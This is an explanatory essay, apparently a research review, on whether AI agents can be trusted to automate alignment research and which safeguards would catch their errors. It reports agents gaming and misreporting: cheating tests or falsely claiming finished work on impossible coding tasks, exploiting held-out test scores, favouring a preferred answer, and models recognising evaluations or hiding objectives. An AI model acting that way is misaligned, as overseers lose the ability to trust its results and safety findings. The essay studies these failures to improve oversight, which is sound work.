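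The reviewers who passed most reports by agents with opposing beliefs similarly saw only the analysis that each agent had chosen. Outside evaluators of whole models often depend on the developer too. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. METR explains this at the top of its summary, and notes that Anthropic could review and edit the text. The assessment concerned capability, but an assessment of alignment would face the same difficulty. An outsider with 212 scores can check whether the conclusion follows from them, but would need much longer to find out whether the benchmarks measure the right things.

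### Why automation could make errors harder to see

Human researchers also choose bad proxies and overlook shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but argue that the same kinds of error will be harder to find when agents do the research, even if no agent intends harm. They give five reasons.

The most important reason is probably optimisation for approval. Developers train agents partly on human judgements of their work, so agents learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice. Suppose a batch of human papers contains 20 obvious errors and 5 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They find 19 errors and miss 6. Now suppose training eliminates the obvious errors but not the subtle ones. Reviewers find 1 error and miss 4. The research has improved, but far less than the reviewers would think, since the errors they find have fallen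 by 95% and the errors they miss by only a third. If training also turns some obvious errors into subtle ones, reviewers could miss more errors than before.

Agents already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. People can catch this fairly easily by running the code. An agent that can't find good evidence of safety could do something similar in a research summary, which people can't check that way.

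Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes, such as the revealing file name "scheming_test.py". Some may be too subtle for any reviewer to look for. Models can sometimes identify a text's author from small clues in its style, so a model might recognise a test because another AI wrote it, even if every word looks natural to a person.

Copies of one model share weights, training data and habits, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Human researchers share biases too, but they attended different universities and disagree with one another's theories, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. Reviewers will also have far more research to read and less time for each experiment. A safety assessment that cites 5,000 experiments has many more possible connections between its pieces of evidence than one that cites 50.

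The last reason is that more advanced systems may produce arguments that depend on concepts people don't have, or on patterns in more data than anyone could read. A reviewer then couldn't find the error even with unlimited time. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, and it doesn't apply to present-day alignment experiments.

All these problems get worse once agents choose the metrics as well as the methods. The agents in Anthropic's April study only tried to raise performance gap recovered, a metric that people had designed. If an agent proposes the next metric and reviewers miss a flaw in it, every later experiment that uses the metric will have the same flaw.

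### Ten favourable results with one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is competent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. Together they look convincing, but all ten may depend on the same theory of how models behave, for example that a model acts out a character it acquired in training. If that theory is wrong, none of the papers is good evidence against scheming.

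Suppose a team thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and runs ten studies to find out. Each study has a 90% chance of producing a "safe" result if the model is safe, and a 30% chance if it is dangerous. A "safe" result is therefore three times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If all ten results are "safe" and the studies' errors are independent, the odds that the model is safe are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

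Now add a 10% chance that the studies share a false assumption, such as that the model can't recognise a test, and that in this case all ten would report "safe" regardless. The probability of ten "safe" reports becomes:

- for a safe model, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.414
- for a dangerous model, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.100

The team thinks it has a 1 in 59,000 chance of releasing a dangerous model, but the real chance is now about 1 in 5.

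| Studies, all reporting "safe" | Odds of safety if errors are independent | Odds with a 10% chance of a shared false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,000 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

Better studies could raise the odds that the model is safe, but not above 10 to 1 while the assumption remains in doubt, because a dangerous model would still get ten "safe" reports at least 10% of the time.

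In this example, ten favourable reports are weaker evidence of safety than four. Ten sound studies would all clear a safe model only 35% of the time, so a perfect record suggests that the studies could not have come out any other way. It raises the probability that the assumption is false from 10% to 39%. If nine studies had reported "safe" and one "dangerous", the odds of safety would be about 2,800 to 1, because the one bad report would prove that the tests could fail a model. In practice, a false assumption seldom rules out unfavourable results completely, but a team that has seen only favourable ones should still consider whether its tests could produce anything else.

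Trusting all AI-generated research less would work reasonably well against errors scattered at random, but it works poorly against a shared assumption. One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that readers who know some of the research is bad, but not which parts, can discount all of it, so the main harm will be wasted effort instead of false confidence. But if the team treats each "safe" report as only half as strong, multiplying the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, ten reports still give odds of 58 to 1. The team has to discount the group of studies as a whole, and it can estimate that discount only if it knows what the studies have in common.

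Dependence between papers can be hard to discover. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. The connections can also change suddenly: if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will become unreliable at once. Picking out a few key papers would make the evidence simpler to combine, but the conclusion would then depend on the judgement of whoever picked them.

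Published safety assessments already have this structure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe hidden misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely in the models it covers. It bases this on four claims about experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the training of the models in question, and the results of their alignment assessment. Experience with earlier models presumably comes partly from similar assessments, so if models have been recognising their tests for some time, the first and last claims both become weaker. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, but Claude may well share blind spots with the models under review.

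Anthropic does revise these judgements. In September it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. That evidence came from tests of hacking ability and apparently not from the tests of alignment.

### Outcomes that nobody can safely test

In most sciences, a false claim that gets past every other check eventually fails in practice. Griffin (2026) explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* why alignment may lack this safeguard. Researchers often have to trade off how directly they test an idea against how safely they test it. For example, giving a new drug to patients is a direct test, but they may die if the drug fails. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may respond differently from people.

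Even the vaguer parts of research on making AI more capable eventually get fairly direct and fairly safe feedback. A good research idea will sooner or later raise a benchmark score, just as a company can see whether it makes money even though nobody can easily grade a document about its culture. For alignment, the most direct experiment would be to release a misaligned superintelligence and observe the catastrophe. The safe alternatives include asking people whether a piece of research looks good, but this rewards convincing mistakes. Griffin concludes that a lot depends on whether researchers can find alignment tasks with reasonably safe and reasonably direct feedback. If they can't, agents may accelerate capabilities much faster than alignment, and alignment could fail even though the problem was solvable.

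The argument applies much less to today's models. When one of them cheats on a task or lies about its code, the harm is usually small and the developer learns something. The worry is that a later model's first serious failure can't be undone, and it's unclear how far lessons from the small failures will carry over to that model.

### How well do people evaluate normal science?

Carlsmith bases his optimism about empirical alignment research on people's good record of evaluating normal science. He credits that record largely to experiments that can prove an idea wrong and to formal methods such as mathematics. He thinks science struggles where these are scarce. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

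By this standard, alignment researchers are fortunate, because they can run the same model a thousand times, change one sentence of its instructions, and examine its internal activity. Terrace couldn't return Nim to an earlier state and repeat a session without the trainer in the room. Kutasov and colleagues used this kind of access to find that two training methods with the same test score had different effects outside that test.

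But good access hasn't always prevented long-lived errors. Most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment counted heavily against it in 1887, but physicists abandoned the idea only after Einstein's theory of 1905. Geneticists spent decades on candidate genes for depression, and false beliefs about p-values have been in psychology textbooks since at least 1958. Where the errors ended, it was usually because of a new kind of evidence, such as a much larger sample or a complete record of what a chimpanzee had signed. More papers of the old kind had only made the errors look better supported.

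So Carlsmith is right that normal science tends to correct itself, but the correction can take longer than an AI developer has. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 appeared about ten weeks apart. At that pace, an error that lasted ten years would persist through about fifty model releases. Agents could speed up the correction as well as the research, and might have done Terrace's counting in an afternoon. But somebody would still have had to ask for the count when nearly everyone in the field thought the apes were talking.

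Carlsmith also acknowledges a limit to his optimism. He considers a safety case, the argument that a particular system is safe enough, to be partly conceptual work, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. So even if ten alignment studies each met the standards of normal science, using them to decide whether a system is safe enough would still depend on the kind of judgement he trusts least.

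## Would researchers lose the taste that catches bad experiments?

Some researchers probably would lose it, although the direct evidence comes from doctors and programmers, not from researchers. The evidence that beginners never learn a skill is stronger than the evidence that experts lose one. AI agents can already outdo experts at designing experiments when the task has a clear score. They seem weaker at doubting a good result, which is the part of research taste that matters most for catching a false safety finding.

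Research taste is skill in choosing which questions, experiments and results deserve effort or suspicion. Judging each of the three is a separate skill, and a person or a model can be good at one and poor at the others. The honesty experiment needs all three. Someone has to decide whether correcting users' false claims is worth studying, and think of adding true claims to the prompts so that a chatbot that contradicts everything will fail. When the score jumps from 62% to 81%, someone also has to wonder whether that is too good and read the transcripts.

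### Choosing what to study

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can recognise a good proposal for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher had scored one at least two points above the other with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and almost all the others did about as well as chance.

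Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs when the two proposals addressed different questions, so it must have been wrong more often than right on the 18 pairs that addressed the same one. A researcher with good taste will sometimes answer a better question than the one asked, but models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question most directly, even though they were instructed not to focus on that.

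The 77% overstates the researchers' performance. Across all their judgements, agreement was 53% before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Baig and colleagues report that only judgements made with strong confidence after a discussion clearly beat chance, at 68%, and that requiring a two-point gap raised agreement further. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't, a point conceded in the reply.

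In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. The test also has no right answers, because it compares models with researchers' preferences rather than with how the projects turned out. Geneticists' hunches about depression genes also sounded expert, but proper tests didn't support them. So it isn't clear that alignment researchers have much of this first skill to lose, at least when judging written proposals.

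Wen and colleagues doubt that automated research needs taste. They argue that if taste only means picking directions that turn out to work, trying many different ones may be enough. For instance, training a model on its own outputs might work better than the more elegant-sounding method of estimating the probability that each of a weak teacher's labels is right. Their agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail.

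This argument is good when trying an idea takes little effort and the score is trustworthy, as it mostly was in their study. It is much weaker when the score is a flawed proxy, because each new direction is another chance to find the flaw, and the idea that exploits it best will score highest. A laboratory that replaces careful choice with variety therefore needs people or agents who are better at questioning whether the top-scoring idea is actually good.

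Agents don't produce much variety by themselves, either, so Wen and colleagues gave each one a different starting point. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods. The ideas of agents without assigned directions soon clustered in a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas beforehand led to the same clustering, which further rounds of sampling and debate reduced but did not eliminate.

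The same thing happened in the August study of ten alignment failures. Anthropic reports that 98% of the agents' proposals for sycophancy relied on the same technique from the literature, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents improved on the standard version, but they made less progress on sycophancy than on any other failure. That may be a coincidence, or sycophancy may just be hard. Human researchers also converge on fashionable methods, but a hundred copies of one model could do so in an afternoon.

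### Designing the experiment

AI is much stronger at the second skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks, including choosing training data, fine-tuning models and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent always carried it out, so a model couldn't win by being a better programmer. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

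The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They used the same coding agent but had no AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They used only the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

They measured taste as efficiency. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months.

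The tasks came with their questions already chosen, so the result doesn't measure the first skill. It also combines the second and third in one number, so a model with excellent designs could score well even if it accepted too many of its results.

The best models did not win by being original, either. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a truly new component. The experts' submissions had none either, though 72% of the experts' submissions combined known parts in new ways. Over 40 hours of computing, good experimental taste probably consists mostly of finding such combinations.

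Alignment researchers seldom have a score as clean as in these tasks. To see how much that mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, and the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since it comes from only four tasks. The experts also never tried the harder version, and their scores might have fallen just as far.

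When the models had no score, they nearly always built their own test. Claude Opus 4.5 usually made it from part of its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test, which is much closer to what a careful researcher would do. Designing a good proxy is one of the hardest parts of alignment research, and the newer model was better at it, at least here.

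### Doubting a good result

The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts who made the strongest attempts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

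Suppose, for example, that scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point. An agent makes a change that does nothing, runs the new version once and compares it with one run of the old version. The difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, so the useless change will look at least 1 point better 24% of the time. If the agent tries 20 useless changes, on average about five will look at least that much better. Running each version five times and comparing the averages reduces the 24% to about 6%, but takes five times as much computing.

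On TasteVal, skipping the repeats may even have been sensible. The models were trying to reach a high score with little computing, and keeping a useless but harmless change barely affects that goal. In a safety assessment, however, falsely believing that a change works is itself the harm. A model could therefore be very efficient by TasteVal's measure and still be a bad judge of whether a training method makes chatbots honest.

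To doubt a result, a researcher usually needs some idea of what it should have been. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. The models' accuracy was already about halfway between that of the crudest forecast, which repeats the last score, and the limit set by random variation between runs. Their forecasts therefore often provide a basis for spotting an unexpected result, whether or not the models act on it.

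In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand and listed the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, though that difference could be due to chance. If more thinking time is enough to bring out these habits, developers may be able to improve the third skill fairly quickly.

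People aren't always good at catching bad experiments either. When an automatic grader flagged a few of Fable 5.2's runs for cheating, peralice at first suspected the grader was wrong.

### What people lose when they stop practising

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the general problem for industrial plants. An operator who supervises an automatic process has to notice when it goes wrong, diagnose the fault and perhaps take over. These tasks need skills that deteriorate when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching the machine may have lost those skills by the time it fails. The failures are also likely to be unusual cases that even a well-practised operator would find hard.

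The best-known modern example comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system, which they used on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after.

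The difference is unlikely to be chance (the p-value was 0.009), but the two groups of patients were not random samples of the same population. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed up capacity, and the centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. The largest falls were at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Even on days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Busier clinics or healthier patients could partly explain that lower rate.

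A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, so the rates in the table can be compared only within a row, not between the two countries.

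| Doctors | Before AI | AI period, with AI | AI period, without AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not studied |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not studied | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not studied | 36.3% |

Allowing for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group performed detectably better or worse at the end than at the beginning. The study was too small to rule out modest changes, especially among the inexperienced doctors, some of whom did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

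Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible. The Polish doctors did worse without AI while still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish doctors may have become less attentive because they were used to having help, and attention can come back. That would be reassuring for medicine but less so for an automated laboratory, where researchers won't have a few months without agents. A researcher who checks one experiment by hand while agents run the other 500 is in much the same position as a Polish doctor on a day without AI.

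Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the full solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. Those with the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27 on average, and they hadn't finished significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, probably because the programmers without AI had made more mistakes and had to fix them.

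How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The four who let it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. The programmers chose their own approach, so those seven may have been more interested or more able. It may also be hard to make people practise without AI, since 35% of the group without AI in the first pilot study used it anyway.

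Looking for a fault in code that appears to work is fairly similar to doubting a result that looks good, though an hour with a software library is very different from a career in research, and being slow to find a fault in code isn't the same as having poor scientific judgement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, people have repeatedly performed better with AI but shown flat or lower ability without it afterwards, though the outcome varies a lot with how they use the AI. It stresses that this doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Companies' usage data mostly show what people can already do with AI, and little about what they are learning.

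In alignment research, I worry more about the next generation of researchers than the present one. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them, and many researchers probably learned what a broken experiment looks like by doing small tasks of that kind.

### When a whole field narrows

Even if every researcher kept their skills, a field could lose its ability to notice mistakes if everyone studied the same things in the same way. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett made this argument in 2024, comparing such a field to a monoculture, a farm with a single crop, which is efficient but can be destroyed by one pest. They warned that scientists may come to favour questions and methods that suit AI, and then mistake those for everything worth studying.

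There is some evidence that research narrows when scientists use AI. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

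A 4.6% reduction is small, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as having larger laboratories. The papers date from 1980 to 2025, so most of that period came before chatbots and research agents. Physics World lists the fields as physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine, which leaves out computer science, where most alignment research belongs. The study is a reason to watch for narrowing in alignment research, but not a basis for estimating how much to expect.

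AI can also broaden a field. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists otherwise have to work out through slow experiments. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that after AlphaFold became available, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on other proteins. Biologists had neglected many of these proteins partly because they were hard to study, and AlphaFold made studying them easier.

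Alignment agents could have either effect. If they make it easy to build a first rough test for a failure that nobody has measured, they may do for neglected failures what AlphaFold did for neglected proteins. But so far they have mostly worked on problems that already had a metric. A laboratory that rewards measurable progress could make rapid gains on ten failures with good benchmarks while hardly anyone studies an eleventh that has none.

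### Would the time saved go into better judgement?

Wen and colleagues expect automation to help human judgement. They write that researchers who work on clearly defined problems have less time for "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". Agents could take over the clearly defined problems and leave people more time for those bets.

That may happen, but researchers won't automatically spend the saved time that way. Statistics packages also saved a lot of tedious work, but in British sociology much of the teaching time went into learning the menus. People may also develop judgement about vague problems by first working on clear ones, in which case handing over all the clear ones would remove that training. Wen and colleagues report spending far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have spent thinking of them, which also means they get less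 practice at coming up with ideas.

More hopefully, people might learn taste faster. A researcher who runs ten experiments a year gets ten chances to find out that a hunch was wrong. With agents, she could get hundreds, and she could ask questions that used to be impractical, such as how far a research direction would get with a given amount of computing. Agents also record their failed attempts by default, whereas scientists rarely publish theirs. A student could read records of a thousand failures in a year, more than most professors have seen.

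To learn much from this, she would probably have to predict each result before looking at it, since reading a summary afterwards takes no judgement. The experiments also have to measure the right thing. After a thousand runs of the honesty experiment, she could become very good at guessing how many of the 500 false claims a chatbot will correct, but she wouldn't know that it also contradicts people who are right unless at least one run had included true claims.

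## Which safeguards would catch ritual and selection in automated research?

Complete logs and fresh tests would catch most selection. Ritual is harder to catch, because a team can register an unsuitable test in advance, run it once, report everything, and get the same wrong answer when it repeats the work. To catch ritual, someone who didn't design the experiment needs to check it, and laboratories can measure how well these reviewers find mistakes.

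### Registering the plan first

A researcher who preregisters a study files a dated plan, stating its main outcome and analysis, before seeing the data. Medicine adopted this on a large scale after the US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials, all funded by one US government institute, that were published before and after 2000. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones (8%).

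Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of the trials might have looked successful, close to the earlier rate. Registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because ordinary care for heart patients had improved by 2000, so a new treatment could add less benefit.

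Registered Reports go further, because a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and promises to publish the study whatever the results. In 2021 Anne Scheel and two colleagues looked at the first hypothesis in 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 Registered Reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Many of the Registered Reports replicated earlier studies, perhaps because somebody already doubted them, but the results supported the hypothesis in only half of the 30 that didn't.

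A plan helps only if somebody compares it with the finished paper. Aline Claesen and colleagues did so for 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plan exactly, one disclosed every departure from it, and nine departed from it and disclosed nothing. A similar project in medicine, led by Ben Goldacre, checked 67 trials in five leading journals. On average, each report left out about five registered outcomes and added about five new ones without disclosure. The journals' editors and reviewers had access to the registered plans throughout. Comparing plans with papers is tedious, but agents could do it for every study, so automation should help here.

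Agents also make it easier to cheat. The date on a heart trial's plan is good evidence that the plan came before the results, because the trial takes years. The honesty experiment takes an evening, so an agent could run it six times, pick the best set of prompts, and then register a plan to use that set. Nothing in the registry would look wrong, because the plan would be dated before the official run.

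Two arrangements would prevent this. The laboratory could record everything an agent runs in a log that the agent can't edit or bypass, so that a reviewer can see what came before the plan. Or someone else could hold the prompts and release them only after the agent has registered its analysis. The second is safer because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the log.

The plan's author matters too. When Claude Code was given an answer to favour, it wrote easier rules for what counted as support, and registering those rules would only have made them look more credible. A separate agent that hasn't been given the preferred answer could write the rules instead.

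A plan can also be so vague that it rules out hardly anything. Bertran and colleagues suggest testing for this by giving the same written specification to many AI analysts and seeing how much their results still differ, which would have been far too expensive with people. If 20 agents follow one plan and get similar answers, the plan has settled the important choices, but if half find an effect and half don't, it has left the answer open.

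A laboratory could let agents explore freely and require registration only for the final experiment, the one that will go into a safety assessment. Agents don't need to plan everything in advance, and in Anthropic's April study, agents with a fixed workflow did worse than agents without one.

### Keeping a test set fresh

A held-out test loses its value when researchers use it repeatedly, even if they never see the questions. Suppose a hidden test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and a server returns a score for each set of answers. An agent submits 100 sets of random answers, reverses every set that scored below half, then answers each question by a majority vote of the 100 sets. It will get about 64% right while knowing nothing about the subject, because each score contains a little information about the answers and the vote combines it. With 1,000 random sets it will get about 87%. On new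 questions it would still get 50%.

Honest researchers can do the same thing by accident if they keep every change that raises the score. In 2015 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a method called the reusable holdout, which limits the damage. The researcher can use a training set freely, but reaches the held-out set only through a program:

1. The researcher asks a question, such as how accurate a certain model is.
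2. The program works out the answer on both sets.
3. If the two answers are close, it returns the answer from the training set, so the researcher learns only that the result held up.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.

When the budget runs out, the researcher needs a new held-out set. Confirming a good result uses none of the budget, so the program can answer a very large number of questions as long as few of them expose a result that fits only the training data.

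Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on random data, with 10,000 records in each of the training and held-out sets and 10,000 variables that had no connection with the outcome. Their simulated analyst kept roughly 500 variables whose chance correlations with the outcome had the same sign in both sets. The resulting model's estimated accuracy was 63% with an ordinary held-out set and about 50%, the correct figure, with the reusable holdout.

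Test sets have often become unreliable through reuse more slowly than theory allows. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that thousands of researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, probably because the new images were a little harder, but the models that had done best on the old test generally did best on the new one too. That is reassuring about human researchers, who mostly weren't trying to extract information from the test. Anthropic's agents in the April study tried harder to do so. Some kept the luckiest of many random seeds, and the only limits that helped were tight ones on submissions.

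The method suits large test sets better than small ones. With 500 prompts, a score of 81% already has a standard error of nearly 2 points, and the added noise would hide many real improvements. The method also can't fix a bad test. If every prompt in the honesty experiment contains a false claim, the held-back prompts will too, and a chatbot that contradicts everything will do as well on them as on the rest.

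### Reporting every reasonable analysis

A journal or laboratory can ask to see all the defensible analyses instead of trying to stop researchers from choosing among them. A specification curve shows them in one chart. The researcher lists the defensible choices, runs every combination, and sorts the estimates from lowest to highest. A grid underneath shows which choices produced each estimate, so a reader can see, for example, whether all the large effects come from one way of handling outliers.

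Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, who developed the method, applied it to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Most of the 1,728 specifications they ran gave estimates in the direction the original study had claimed, but very few of the estimates were statistically significant.

Someone still has to decide which specifications are reasonable, and Bertran and colleagues note that a researcher can be selective in that choice too. A list of 1,728 analyses looks thorough even if its author left out the inconvenient ones.

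Miao and colleagues let agents make the list, using their 4,392 reviewed analyses of the immigration question as a map of what a reasonable analyst might do. They then defined the m-value (m stands for multiverse), which is roughly the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

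The m-value is like a p-value, except that it is calculated by varying the analysis instead of the data. Suppose agents produce 200 reasonable versions of the honesty experiment, with different prompts, graders and rules for unusable answers. The team reported a gain of 19 percentage points. If only 3 of the 200 versions show a gain that large, m is 2 × 3/200 = 0.03, and the team has reported an unusually flattering version.

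The map for the immigration question cost about $100, and anyone can use it to check other claims about the same question and data. Miao and colleagues used it on 897 analyses from the 42 human teams. If the teams had in effect drawn their analyses at random from the map, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% would have had one below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses.

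Miao and colleagues consider this excess consistent with substantial selective reporting, but some analyses may also have been unusual because the researchers knew something the agents didn't. About a fifth of the human analyses, roughly 180, used types of statistical model that the agents never produced. Only about 76 more analyses than expected fell in the extreme 5%, so unfamiliar methods could in principle account for the whole excess.

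The result hardly depended on which company's agent made the map. Maps made by Codex and Claude Code agreed on 93% of the decisions about whether a human analysis was below 0.05. But both models learned from much the same published research, so they may leave out the same analyses. To find these omissions, a laboratory could ask a few people from other fields to add analyses and count how many the agents had missed.

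Miao and colleagues suggest also using the m-value for AI evaluations, where the conclusion can depend on which benchmark a developer reports. It should work well against a developer who picks the best of six benchmarks, but it would not detect a flaw that all the alternatives share. If all 200 versions of the honesty experiment lack true claims, a gain of 19 points will look typical.

### Testing the reviewers

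A laboratory can test its reviewers by giving them work that contains known mistakes. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each paper they sent to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper. Some of them then had training, which made little difference, and the averages for the next two papers were 2.7 and 3.0.

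Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a team hides 20 errors in a hundred agent-written reports, and reviewers find 12 of them, or 60%, along with 30 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reports had about 30/0.6 = 50 real errors, of which about 20 remain.

The assumption in that calculation is doubtful for agents. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that people notice, so the ones that remain are probably harder to find than any a person would think to plant. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to catch them with the help of other agents. The exercise would show which kinds of error escape and how serious they are, and would compare review methods.

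Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 with a model instead of a set of papers. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which failed, was the only one that could talk to the model but not examine its internal workings and training data. With only four teams the evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that access matters a great deal.

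Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing agents on finished projects. An agent would get the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a real project and continue the work, and the researchers would compare the result with what people did. The project has to be more recent than the agent's training data, or the agent may remember the answer.

The closest thing to this so far is a test in which Alizadeh and colleagues had agents rerun the code behind published papers. Codex got only 62.1% of the results right, far fewer than Claude Code. Memorization probably didn't explain the scores, because both agents did about as well on papers published after their training data ended. About a quarter of the answers Codex gave were wrong. A wrong answer is worse than an error message because the wrong number may end up in a safety assessment.

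Rerunning code is a clearly defined task, but it repeats any flaw in the original design. Testing an agent's judgement would require projects in which the researchers drew a conclusion that later turned out to be false. A laboratory could mix these with projects whose conclusions held up, give the agent the evidence available at the time, and see whether it can tell which conclusions were false.

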